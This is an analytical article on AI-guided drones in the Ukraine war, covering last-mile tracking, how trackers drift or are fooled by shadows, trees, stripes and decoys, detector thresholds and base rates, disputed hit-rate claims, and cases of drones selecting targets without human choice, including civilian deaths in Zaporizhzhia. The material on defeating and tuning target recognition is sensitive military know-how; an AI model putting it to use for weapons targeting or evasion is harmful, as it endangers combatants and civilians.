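This type of software follows the truck much as the image tracker in a Reaper's camera turret would. It stores a small picture of the marked object, called a patch, and looks for the closest match in each new frame of video. But on an FPV drone the tracker steers the weapon itself, so if the truck slides to the left of the picture, the drone turns left. The software has to keep refreshing the patch because the object looks larger as the drone gets closer and may have turned. Nobody can correct an FPV drone's tracker once the link fails, whereas a Reaper's sensor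 operator can make corrections until the missile lands.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes the handover as the pilot sees it. Russian forces reportedly intercepted the footage from a Ukrainian drone's video signal. Early in the flight, the screen shows several lost-signal warnings. At 56 seconds, the system is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target, and six seconds later the message has changed from "Aim" to "Attacking". The pilot may have been watching the target for longer, but marking it took six seconds at most. The reported signal losses all came before the lock, so the footage is better evidence of how the handover works than of a drone hitting a target without a link.

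While the link lasts, the pilot can still influence the attack. VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used systems, lets the pilot make small adjustments to the drone's path during the dive. Without a link, the drone flies at the point it locked onto. Operators told CSIS that they expect a hit within a "reasonable impact radius", so the drone will probably hit the tank but not necessarily its weakest part.

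### Following one object and recognising a kind of object

A patch tracker only matches patterns, so if the pilot marks a bush, the drone will attack the bush. Recognition software instead uses a neural network, which developers train on many labelled pictures until it can assign targets that weren't in those pictures to a class, such as tanks or trucks. Ukrainian developers can use a set of 5 million labelled battlefield frames, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. But if two tanks are side by side, the label "tank" fits both, and the network needs other information to tell which one the pilot marked.

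Newer modules use both methods. In principle, the network finds every truck in the frame, and the tracker keeps the one closest to where the marked truck was a moment earlier. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, said in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that one of the biggest changes in his software was the ability to recognise a target as it passes through shadows or a line of trees. A tracker that only follows a set of pixels tends to lose the target there.

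Recognition software still misses many targets. The ministry says its Avengers software detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment visible in video streams and takes 2.2 seconds per item. Avengers analyses video for Ukraine's battlefield command system, so a small computer on a cheap drone may well do worse. The ministry doesn't say how often the software mistakes other things for enemy equipment. That rate would be more useful for judging terminal guidance, because the pilot has already found the target and the main danger is that the software matches it to something else.

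Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that the software can tell a tank from a person but can't reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Much of the video that developers train it on comes from cheap analogue cameras. When a pilot marks someone as an enemy soldier, the software therefore has no good way to check that the pilot is right.

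### How a tracker loses its target

The target is hard to track early in the attack because it looks small from far away. With a camera that has a 90-degree field of view and a picture 1,280 pixels wide, a vehicle 6 metres long spans about 8 pixels at 500 metres and about 77 at 50 metres. Magnification helps, but the tracker may still have little more than a blurred patch to follow at first.

The smudge grows slowly at first and very fast at the end. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the vehicle's image doubles in width between two seconds and one second before impact. The tracker has to keep refreshing its patch to match, and each refresh can add a little of the background. If the patch gradually fills with the wall behind the vehicle, the tracker follows the wall instead. Engineers call this drift. Refreshing less often reduces drift but makes it more likely that the patch no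 longer resembles the target.

In January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle but hit a pile of debris. Drift is one possible explanation, though a video of the strike can't show what went wrong in the software.

| Situation | Software that follows a patch | Software that recognises a kind of object |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke, dust or trees hide the target | May settle on whatever now looks most similar | Detects nothing until enough of the target is visible |
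| A similar vehicle passes close by | May switch to the wrong vehicle | Detects both, and may confuse which one the pilot marked |
| The target grows on the screen | Loses the target if the patch is out of date | Copes well if the training pictures covered many sizes |
| Shadow or poor light | Often loses the match, because the pattern of light and dark has changed | Copes better, until the outline disappears |
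| Decoy | Follows whatever the pilot marked, real or fake | May classify a good copy as the real thing |

Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that trees confused the targeting software and that it could mistake puddles with a metallic sheen for vehicles. He found the software most useful when a target was already burning and clearly visible. In one attack on a hidden vehicle in Kharkiv region, his team switched the software on only after an earlier drone had hit it.

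The puddle error is a recognition failure, because a patch tracker does not classify objects. The difference between recognition and patch tracking also helps explain why Russian forces have painted some vehicles with zebra-like stripes. Experts quoted in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* believe the stripes are meant to confuse software trained on the usual shapes and camouflage. Bold stripes would, if anything, give a patch tracker a clearer pattern to follow once a pilot had marked the vehicle. The article also reports the ministry's claim that its software can distinguish decoys by shape, surface and heat, but gives no error rate.

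### Ukraine's figures and the September 2026 test

The ministry says that Ukrainian units use more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems to strike targets, and that over 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones. It wants every drone on the front line to have computer vision and AI. These figures indicate the size of the industry, but they include navigation and target recognition as well as terminal guidance, and they don't measure how widely each system is used.

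In September 2026 the ministry also said that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it published no starting figure. Using ten times as many guidance modules with the same hit rate would produce the same increase. If accurate, the claim is good evidence of wider use, but it doesn't show whether the drones have become more likely to hit.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence ran a more informative test that month with Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven companies passed, and the ministry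 recommended their systems for purchase.

All seven companies had the same task in what the ministry calls the first large-scale test of its kind. The buyer ran the test, which makes it better evidence than a maker's test of its own product, but the buyer also wants to show progress.

Two hits in three attempts is a fairly low bar. If a system hits with probability p on each attempt, it passes with probability

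3p² − 2p³.

A system that hits its target 70 percent of the time would pass the test about 78 percent of the time. If all seven companies had such systems, at least six would pass in roughly 53 percent of tests. If every system hit only half the time, at least six would pass in about 6 percent of tests. The result therefore makes a typical hit rate of 50 percent or less look unlikely, but it is consistent with systems that miss three times in ten.

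The ministry's account also doesn't mention smoke, trees, decoys or a second vehicle of the same type, the conditions in which a tracker is most likely to lose its target or switch to another. The test shows that several companies' drones can do the basic task of homing in on a moving vehicle, which was in doubt a year earlier.

### Who measured the hit rates

The Fourth Law has claimed that the module makes hits two to five times as frequent, but it has also given lower figures. Militarnyi's *The Fourth Law Attracts Axon Investment to Advance AI Drone Solutions* reports the company's figure as two to four times, and dev.ua's *The founder of miltech startup TheFourthLaw said the company's autonomy module increases* reports that Azhnyuk put it at two to three times. Defence Matters, reporting on the two-to-four figure, noted that nobody had published independent test data.

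The multiple depends on the jamming and the pilots' skill as well as the product, so the differences don't necessarily mean that anyone is being dishonest.

Azhnyuk also told the Kyiv Independent that in preliminary results from one brigade, the share of drones hitting their targets rose from 20 to 80 percent. Another unit hit its targets with all of its first 10 launches, according to a Le Monde report relayed by RBC-Ukraine. Ten launches are too few to be conclusive, because a system that hits 80 percent of the time has about an 11 percent chance of hitting with all 10.

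People CSIS interviewed at several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. CSIS summarises these estimates as a gain of three to four times, but the ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 8 times. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without the software, so reaching 70 to 80 percent would be a gain of only about 1.4 to 2.7 times for them.

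The hit rate also depends on whether it is counted from launch or from the lock. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, loses 40 on the way and hits with 20 of the other 60. Perfect terminal guidance could at most triple the hits, to 60. The unit could then truthfully report a hit rate of 60 percent counted from launch or 100 percent counted from the lock. A rate of 80 percent counted from launch would require at least four out of five drones to get close enough for a pilot to mark a target, which is unlikely given heavy jamming along the whole front. Some of the highest figures probably leave out drones that never got that close.

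Terminal guidance probably makes an average pilot substantially more likely to hit the target under jamming. The exact multiple is unknown outside the armies and companies that hold the records.

### How well the sceptics' case has aged

The head of the Ukrainian firm Twist Robotics told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, but that interest had fallen sharply by June. By this account, another company had sold cheap kits without training, crews had set them up badly, and soldiers had concluded that the guidance didn't work. The account comes from that company's competitor, but it shows why a manufacturer's careful trial may not predict an ordinary unit's results.

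On 2 June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither army was using AI drones on the battlefield at scale. It quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years and called it "raw". He said the drones had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target at 500 metres. Guidance worked better on fixed-wing drones that flew longer distances. Later in 2025 a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade told Euromaidan Press much the same, and added that vehicles driving over uneven ground were a particular problem.

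By October 2025, DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) described last-mile targeting as "fairly standard" across Ukraine's FPV drones. The Kyiv Independent agreed that it was widespread but compared it to the focus tracking that good cameras have had for years. Bondar suspected that marketing drove much of the talk about AI.

The journalist David Axe argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) that the early disappointment is now out of date. He writes that short-range FPV drones got AI targeting on a large scale from 2025, followed in 2026 by fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply routes well behind the front. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, offers some outside evidence of results. It reports that, by analysts' assessment, intermediate-range drones with semi-autonomous homing made 130 strikes on Russian logistics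 vehicles in May 2026. The count leaves out misses, so it can't be used to calculate a hit rate.

Axe is probably right about adoption. The September 2026 test also addresses the two most specific complaints of 2025, since the target was moving and the drones had to lock on from at least 500 metres. It doesn't address the complaints about forests, puddles and hidden vehicles, which concern the places where soldiers and their equipment shelter. Better guidance wouldn't contradict Bondar's point about soldiers and civilians either, because a drone can follow a person perfectly without information about who that person is.

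### Russian weapons of the same type

Russia appears to have been the first to use this kind of guidance in combat. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian forces began using machine vision with the Lancet-3 loitering munition in mid to late 2023. Ukraine's then digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, was still promising an equivalent in February 2024, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision that March.

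The evidence for the Lancet's abilities was weaker than its reputation suggested. Combat videos suggested that it could hit some artillery and rocket launchers, but didn't show it going after camouflaged targets. By February 2024 Western experts were questioning how automated it was and how reliably it recognised objects. Such videos are a poor basis for judging a tracker, because armies rarely publish their misses and viewers usually can't tell whether software or a pilot was steering.

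Russian developers announced in May 2025 that they had begun mass production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone. They say an operator chooses the target and the drone then strikes it autonomously, without satellite navigation or contact with the pilot. Ukrainian drones divide the work in much the same way, and Hindustan Times reported in October 2026 that both sides now use last-mile autonomy routinely. These accounts include no Russian equivalent of Ukraine's September test, so any comparison of hit rates would be guesswork.

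### How old can a human choice be?

Once the link is gone, nobody can call off the attack, so it relies on what the pilot saw when marking the target. The table shows how much can change before impact, based on assumed speeds of 20 metres per second for the small drones, 30 for the long-range drone, 1.5 for a person walking and 15 (54 kilometres an hour) for a car.

| Distance left after the person's last input | Time to impact | How far a walker gets | How far a car gets |
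|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m, as with The Fourth Law's module | 25 seconds | 38 m | 375 m |
| 1 km, the lock-on range of another Ukrainian system, ZIR | 50 seconds | 75 m | 750 m |
| 3 km, the distance over which ZIR can operate autonomously | 2.5 minutes | 225 m | 2.3 km |
| 100 km, a possible future range | 56 minutes | 5 km | 50 km |

Anyone within 38 metres of a truck when the pilot marks it could be next to it by the time the drone arrives. The pilot can see much of that area on the screen before handing control to the drone, but nobody could check everyone within 5 kilometres.

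The last row is an extrapolation from a trial that the Kyiv Independent described in October 2025. An American V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a car on a training field in western Ukraine from every angle. It sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, the D4, which used them to find the same car. Light rain blurred the D4's camera, and the drone flew off course for about 20 minutes, but it eventually reached the car without the operators taking control. The newspaper estimated that this method could extend last-mile targeting to 100 kilometres or more.

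There is a good case that a person still selects the target when a drone homes in on a marked object. The person looked at one particular object and decided to attack it, as the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires. Unlike the user of an autonomous weapon as the ICRC defines it, a pilot who marks a truck 500 metres away also knows the target in advance, and knows the time and place of impact to within a few seconds and a few hundred metres.

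Armed forces have also long used weapons that nobody can call back after launch. A long-range artillery shell is in the air for about a minute, and a Shahed-type drone may fly for hours towards a building that someone chose before launch. Few people would say that the shell or the Shahed selected its target. If a person's choice of target became invalid just because time had passed, the choices made for most long-range weapons would be invalid too.

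The opposing case is that a pilot who marks a vehicle for a tracking drone, unlike gunners firing a shell, doesn't choose where the attack happens. A shell lands roughly where the gunners aimed, regardless of what has moved since they fired. A tracking drone flies to wherever its software locates the target, which may be a street the pilot never saw. By then the vehicle may have stopped beside a bus, or its crew may have surrendered.

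A tracker can also lead a drone to hit something the pilot didn't choose. Suppose the marked van goes under trees and two similar vans come out. If the software follows the closer match, it has made a choice that no person made, even though a person marked the first van. Better recognition makes this harder to notice. A drone that can find its target again after a shadow or a treeline is more reliable, but it can also continue where an older tracker would have lost the target.

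Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, makes a broader objection in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. He calls the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because people come under pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. His objection applies much better to software that proposes targets than to a plain patch tracker, since the pilot gets no recommendation from a patch tracker to defer to.

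Official statements are unclear about what the human decides. The ministry's *Smart weapons* page says that a human operator makes the final decision on target selection and engagement. Its page on the September test says that a human decides "to carry out a strike". But in Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, the same announcement says only that a human decides to use the AI, and RBC-Ukraine's report of the test says that the military will decide whether to use the function on particular missions. The differences may come only from translation, but they matter because a commander who switches on a function for a mission hasn't necessarily chosen a target.

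The distinction between a target that a person chose earlier and one that no person chose matters most for middle-strike drones. According to the ministry's description, reported by Euromaidan Press, an operator flies the drone to a designated area, where the software recognises a target and marks it. An analyst from the defence publisher Janes gives a similar account of the Hornet drone in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). If no person confirms that mark, no person has chosen the target, and the drone belongs with weapons that pick from a target class.

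After a person gives a drone a specific target, the time until it strikes is a good measure of the danger to bystanders. Who selected the target depends less on that time than on whether the tracker kept the object in view. A 25-second dive with an unbroken lock on one vehicle is human selection in any ordinary sense. An hour's flight to find a particular parked car may be too, if nothing else in the area could match the pictures the drone was given. If the car has gone and the drone searches a town for something similar, the software is selecting the target, however carefully a person chose the original.

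An army that wanted only the pilot to select targets could require a drone to abandon its attack when it loses the marked object, instead of looking for the closest match. This rule would waste some drones whose targets had only passed behind a tree. None of the published hit rates shows how many fewer targets drones would hit under such a rule.

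## Drones that choose their own target

When nobody marks an individual target, people choose only the class of object to attack, the area, and the time limit. The software then picks an object that fits.

Suppose an officer sends a drone to a stretch of road for half an hour with permission to attack military trucks. If 200 vehicles an hour use the road, about 100 will pass while the drone is there, and the officer will have seen none of them. The officer may know that the enemy supplies its guns along the road and that most civilians have left. But the permission covers a military truck full of prisoners as well as one full of ammunition, and only somebody watching the trucks has a chance of noticing the difference.

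So the officer's decision rests on knowledge of the place, and the choice of object rests on how well the software recognises things.

### How a detector scores what it sees

The recognition software is usually a detector. In each video frame, it draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box a score between 0 and 1 for every class it was trained to recognize. One box might get 0.83 for "tank" and 0.10 for "tractor". The score roughly measures how strongly the pixels resemble the training pictures of that class. A score of 0.83 means an 83 percent chance of a tank only if developers have checked the scores against what the objects actually were, in conditions like those in which the drone will operate.

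Merlin Hipp, founder of the German firm Lancelot Systems, showed Euromaidan Press a model that he said could identify Russian targets with more than 80 percent certainty. Some vehicles near the camera scored as high as 90 percent, and those in the background scored lower. But the pictures all showed combat vehicles. To judge whether such a model could safely select targets, one would also need to know how it scores civilian vehicles, such as farm tractors.

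Someone also has to set a threshold, the score above which the drone attacks. A tank under a net may score low and a tractor may score high, so no threshold separates targets from other objects perfectly. The table uses invented rates for 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets.

| Threshold | Real targets caught | Other objects wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
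|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 10% | 97 | 990 | 9% |
| Medium | 90% | 2% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 60 | 10 | 86% |

A higher threshold makes each attack more likely to be aimed at a real target, but the drone also flies past more real targets. Bad conditions worsen this tradeoff. A Ukrainian drone programmer told Euromaidan Press that detection quickly becomes less reliable when the target covers only a few pixels. Snow can also confuse a model trained on other weather. After Ukraine's Spiderweb attack on Russian air bases in 2025, Russian crews repainted aircraft and laid tyres on them, which may also have confused detection models. A unit whose drones keep coming down without finding anything has a reason to lower the threshold, which means accepting more false targets.

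### Why a good test result can mislead

At the medium threshold, this invented detector would do very well in a test with equal numbers of targets and other objects. It would sort 94 percent of them correctly, and 98 percent of its flags would be right. Its performance in the field depends heavily on the base rate, the share of objects in the area that really are targets. If r is the base rate, c the share of real targets the detector catches and f the share of other objects it wrongly flags, then

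share of flags that are correct = rc ÷ (rc + (1 − r)f).

Here c is 90 percent and f is 2 percent throughout:

| Real targets among 10,000 objects | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000, as in the test | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. Where targets are rare, a detector with a 2 percent error rate wrongly flags more objects than there are targets, because there are so many other objects. When one object in a hundred is a target, a drone that dives at the first object it flags would attack the wrong thing about seven times in ten.

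The same software is much safer when a pilot checks its choices. Suppose a pilot reviews the 288 flags in the third row and approves 95 percent of the correct ones and 5 percent of the false ones. The pilot would approve attacks on about 86 real targets and 10 false ones, so roughly 90 percent of the approved attacks would be correct. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a good decoy may fool both the pilot and the software.

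Developers can also require a high score in several frames in a row. This removes errors that appear only briefly, but it doesn't help when a tractor looks like a howitzer from every angle.

The person who sets the area can do more than the developer to reduce errors, because the area largely determines the base rate. Along an evacuated front line, nearly every armoured vehicle is military, though it may belong to the drone operator's own army. On a busy road 50 kilometres behind the front, most trucks may be civilian. Neither army has published the rate at which its software flags the wrong objects, so outsiders cannot calculate how often such drones would err in either place.

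### What the reported cases establish

Five cases come up most often in arguments about whether such weapons already exist. The evidence that a weapon can select targets is generally better than the evidence that it did so in a particular attack.

| Case | Can the weapon select targets? | Did it do so in a known attack? | Did someone die as a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, since the early 1990s | Yes, by design | Public records of combat use are thin | Not established |
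| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Disputed | Not established | Not established |
| Test near Bakhmut, 2024 | Yes, according to the maker | Rests on the maker's word | Probably, if the maker is right |
| V2U, since 2025 | Probably | Likely, but some could have had pilots | Not established for a specific attack |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Probably | Probably, on circumstantial evidence | Three people died, but a miss seems to have killed them |

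Weapons that strike without a person choosing the victim have existed since the landmine, as a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations points out in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026). Unlike a landmine, which stays where it is laid, a drone can search for a victim.

The Israeli Harpy was selecting its own targets decades before neural networks were good enough to recognise vehicles. Its crew sends it to an area, where it circles and scans for radio pulses that match a stored list of radar signals. When it detects one, it dives at the source. Nobody chooses the individual radar, so the Harpy is an autonomous weapon under both the Pentagon's definition and the ICRC's.

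The Harpy's detection problem is unusually easy because very few things other than an air-defence radar emit a similar signal. This means f in the formula is close to zero, so most flags can be right even where radars are rare. But the signal doesn't show who is standing beside the radar, and the Harpy can't check.

The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, became famous on much weaker evidence. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The panel added that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

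Many news reports took this to be the first killing by an autonomous drone. But the panel didn't describe a specific Kargu-2 strike, identify anyone killed in one, or give evidence that software rather than an operator had picked a target. Its sentence also covered remotely piloted aircraft, so it didn't attribute any death specifically to the Kargu-2. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone can't attack unless an operator presses the button. STM had an interest in saying so, but the panel's report doesn't refute it.

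### The test near Bakhmut

New Scientist reported on 10 June 2026 that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in Ukraine two years earlier. The only source for the claim is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He told the magazine about it at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Ars Technica's headline that month called the drones' use a "one-time test".

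By his account, a team switched ten quadcopters to what they called "Terminator mode" and sent them to the front line to search for and attack targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. The drones sent back no video. According to Niles in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, the team later flew piloted drones over the area and found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

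Tom's Hardware calls the interview the most compelling evidence yet that humans have died at the sole discretion of an AI, but the earlier evidence is weak. Nobody saw the drones strike, and near Chasiv Yar in 2024 many other weapons could have killed two soldiers and destroyed a truck. If the team photographed the same ground just before the test, the bodies would be much better evidence, but none of these accounts mention such pictures. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones and has reason to impress buyers. But he was admitting to something that Ukraine officially doesn't do, and it would be odd to invent that at an embassy event.

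Niles reports that Ukrainian military officials didn't answer New Scientist's questions, and that officials at the news conference said humans make the final decision. That statement describes policy and doesn't directly deny the test.

By Kokhanovskyy's own figures, ten drones hit two soldiers and a truck, so at least seven found nothing, missed or attacked something already hit. That seems less impressive than his claim that "everything it sees will be killed." No one could tell what the drones had passed over. Since such software can't reliably tell the two armies' soldiers apart, the team must have relied mainly on sending the drones where no Ukrainians should be.

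Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the trial. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, one academic concluded from this that the attack must have shown keeping a human in the loop works better. Poor results could explain why there was no second trial, but so could Ukraine's restrictions on autonomous attacks against people.

### The Russian V2U

There is more physical evidence for the V2U, a Russian attack drone, because Ukraine has captured several. Ukraine's military intelligence said in a June 2025 analysis that the drone could search for and select targets by itself, according to Censor.NET's *Selects targets using AI*. The drone contained a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module that can run neural networks. It had only one satellite navigation receiver, so the analysts thought it probably navigated by comparing its camera images with stored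 photographs of the ground.

The analysts also found a modem with a Ukrainian mobile phone card, through which a pilot could fly the drone by hand. This is hard to reconcile with a CSIS study that found intercepted V2Us lacked the communication parts an operator would need. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. Both findings could be correct if Russia later removed the modem or built several versions, but then evidence from one V2U wouldn't necessarily apply to another.

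Bondar also relied on the drones' behaviour. They flew through areas where radio contact was impossible, selected targets independently, and seemed to use markings on one another's wings to stay together. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, written in June 2025, describes one such attack, based on posts by Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash". On 24 May, seven V2Us formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk, then reportedly dived at a cluster of cars and people in its market.

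If software chose those targets, the detector may not have made a mistake. Calibre Defence notes that soldiers on both sides use civilian vehicles to reach the front, and that nobody outside Russia knew what the V2U's developers had trained it to attack. Its targets might have included ordinary cars. A soldier's pickup and a shopper's pickup would then be in the same target class, and a more accurate detector would find more of both. To avoid this, the developers would have to choose a different class or keep the drone away from villages.

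Other specialists were more sceptical than Bondar. In the April 2026 article by Euromaidan Press, Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia researcher at the Institute for the Study of War, said that "the automatic decision-making component is still missing". According to the article's headline, killer robots didn't exist yet, but one interviewee, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard, said that both sides already had the capability and rarely used it. Some of this disagreement is probably about whether a weapon must pick its own targets reliably to count as a killer robot, or whether doing so occasionally is enough.

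### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48 in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing type that, by Bondar's account, began with volunteers and civilian engineers before the state paid for mass production. According to Hindustan Times, citing a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, the Russian operators had sent the drone towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. It missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there.

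Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out what the claim of autonomy rests on:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting.
- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules. Times reporters photographed one in each of two drones that had failed to explode.
- Ukrainian officials said a module was unencrypted, so specialists could read the stored terrain images and the code, which showed what kinds of target the drone would recognise and attack.

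The photographs provide evidence that was missing a few weeks earlier, when TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* reported that no independent laboratory had confirmed the chip in a recovered Molniya. Nvidia doesn't sell the module in Russia, but it is available through resale markets, as Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*.

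A module alone proves little, since the same computer can run navigation or terminal guidance. The missing antennas and the silence are good evidence that nobody was steering. The code is the most important evidence that software chose the target, because a drone that only flies to a fixed point does not need to recognise propane tanks. But outsiders have only the Ukrainian officials' description of that code, and Outlook India (2026) notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed any autonomous targeting. Meduza also points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article, so investigators are partly drawing conclusions about this drone from similar ones.

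The claim that the drone was aiming at propane tanks is also an inference. The tanks were at the petrol station, and investigators say the developers had trained the software to recognise such containers. No one has published a record of what the drone detected in its last seconds.

Whether software selected the target or only the point to hit is also less clear than most headlines suggest. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had directed the drone towards a specific place. If they had decided to destroy that petrol station and the software only picked its most explosive part, a person arguably selected the target. If the station was only a place to start looking, and the drone would have gone on to attack tanks elsewhere, the software selected it. Hindustan Times takes the latter view,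 reporting that the operators designated no target. The answer depends on how far the drone was allowed to search, which is missing from the published accounts.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the drone failed to clear a building. This suggests that the steering failed, so the deaths probably don't show that the software mistook people or a house for propane tanks. A piloted drone can hit a building too, but if the drone was working, its pilot might have turned it away on seeing people below. Nobody could do that here. People had also chosen to send explosives towards a petrol station in a city, which endangered residents however well the detector worked.

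Kateryna Bondar told the Times that this was the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Her April study had already mentioned "civilian casualties" from the V2U, but casualties can mean injuries, so the two statements don't necessarily conflict.

Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says Ukraine is also testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza wrote in August that nobody had reported deaths from them.

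Some other claims have much less evidence behind them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, a Ukrainian general described the MS001, a version of the Shahed, as a "digital predator" that picks the highest-value target it sees. He cited the Jetson module inside it, but the module is weak evidence of that ability unless investigators can also read the software.

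### The military case and the objections

A drone that selects its own target needs no link that an enemy can jam, and it sends no signal that could reveal its operator's location. Developers told Euromaidan Press that crews could also launch from further away and would need less piloting skill. Drones that home in on a marked target offer some of these benefits and still let a pilot choose the target, provided the link lasts long enough for the pilot to mark it.

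The saving in people is harder to get any other way. According to Calibre Defence, a fibre-optic drone occupies one operator for its whole flight, whereas one soldier could launch a whole group of V2Us. This is a serious argument for an army as short of soldiers as Ukraine's, and it is strongest where almost everything in the area is a legitimate target. Elsewhere, the software saves labour mostly because nobody has to look at each object before attacking it, and the base-rate example shows how many wrong attacks that look can prevent.

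People also make terrible mistakes, and software doesn't get tired or angry. A detector might eventually be better than an exhausted pilot at telling a tank from a tractor, and Hipp expects the next version of his model to match the best drone pilots. But finding vehicles is the easier part of the job. A pilot may also have to notice that a soldier is surrendering or that a truck is carrying the wounded, and a high score for "truck" doesn't indicate either. A flaw in the software is also present in every drone that runs that version, whereas a bad pilot endangers only the people near that pilot's targets.

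Euromaidan Press reports that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, worry that false positives would lead drones to attack their own side. A commander can keep friendly troops out of the search area, but front lines shift, and a drone without a link can't receive the new boundary.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that AI weapons adapt in real time and so may behave in ways their designers didn't foresee. This seems overstated for the drones in these cases. Hindustan Times describes the Russian approach as a narrow classifier that recognises a single class of object, and such software probably doesn't learn during flight. The unpredictability comes mainly from the surroundings, because the commander doesn't know which objects the drone will encounter. Restricting where and when the drone operates reduces this uncertainty considerably but can't remove it.

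His point about responsibility is more persuasive. He writes that the operators in Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim", and it is hard to show that they intended those deaths. Critics usually reply that commanders remain responsible for any weapon they launch. That reply is strong when a commander knew the area was full of civilians or never asked about the software's error rate, but weaker when the commander took reasonable care and the drone failed in a way nobody observed.

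Small Wars Journal adds that these drones may leave no operator logs or video, making violations harder to prove and easier to deny. The Zaporizhzhia investigators relied on drones that had failed to explode and a module that somebody had left unencrypted. An army could record what each drone saw, but a drone with no link to transmit the recording would usually destroy it when it exploded.

Some people object even to a drone that makes no mistakes. One academic told New Scientist that the Bakhmut attack was, in Tom's Hardware's words, a theft of human dignity. On this view, someone should have to consider a person before killing them. Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer that artillery also kills people nobody has considered individually, since gunners often fire at places where they have seen nobody. That is a fair answer to the claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely impersonal,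 but a weaker one if the aim is to make war less impersonal than artillery has already made it.

### How common are these attacks?

People cite two incidents as killings by drones that choose their own target. Two soldiers died near Bakhmut, if Kokhanovskyy is right, and three civilians died in Zaporizhzhia. In mid-November 2026, Castellanos-Jankiewicz still cited only these two incidents.

The V2U has flown far more often than that suggests. In May 2025 Beskrestnov reported 30 to 50 sorties a day in three areas of the front, according to Calibre Defence. Some of these may have had pilots, and many presumably hit nothing. Ukraine produced 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, or about 4,100 a day. Even 50 V2U sorties a day would be little more than 1 percent of that number, though this compares Russian flights with Ukrainian production.

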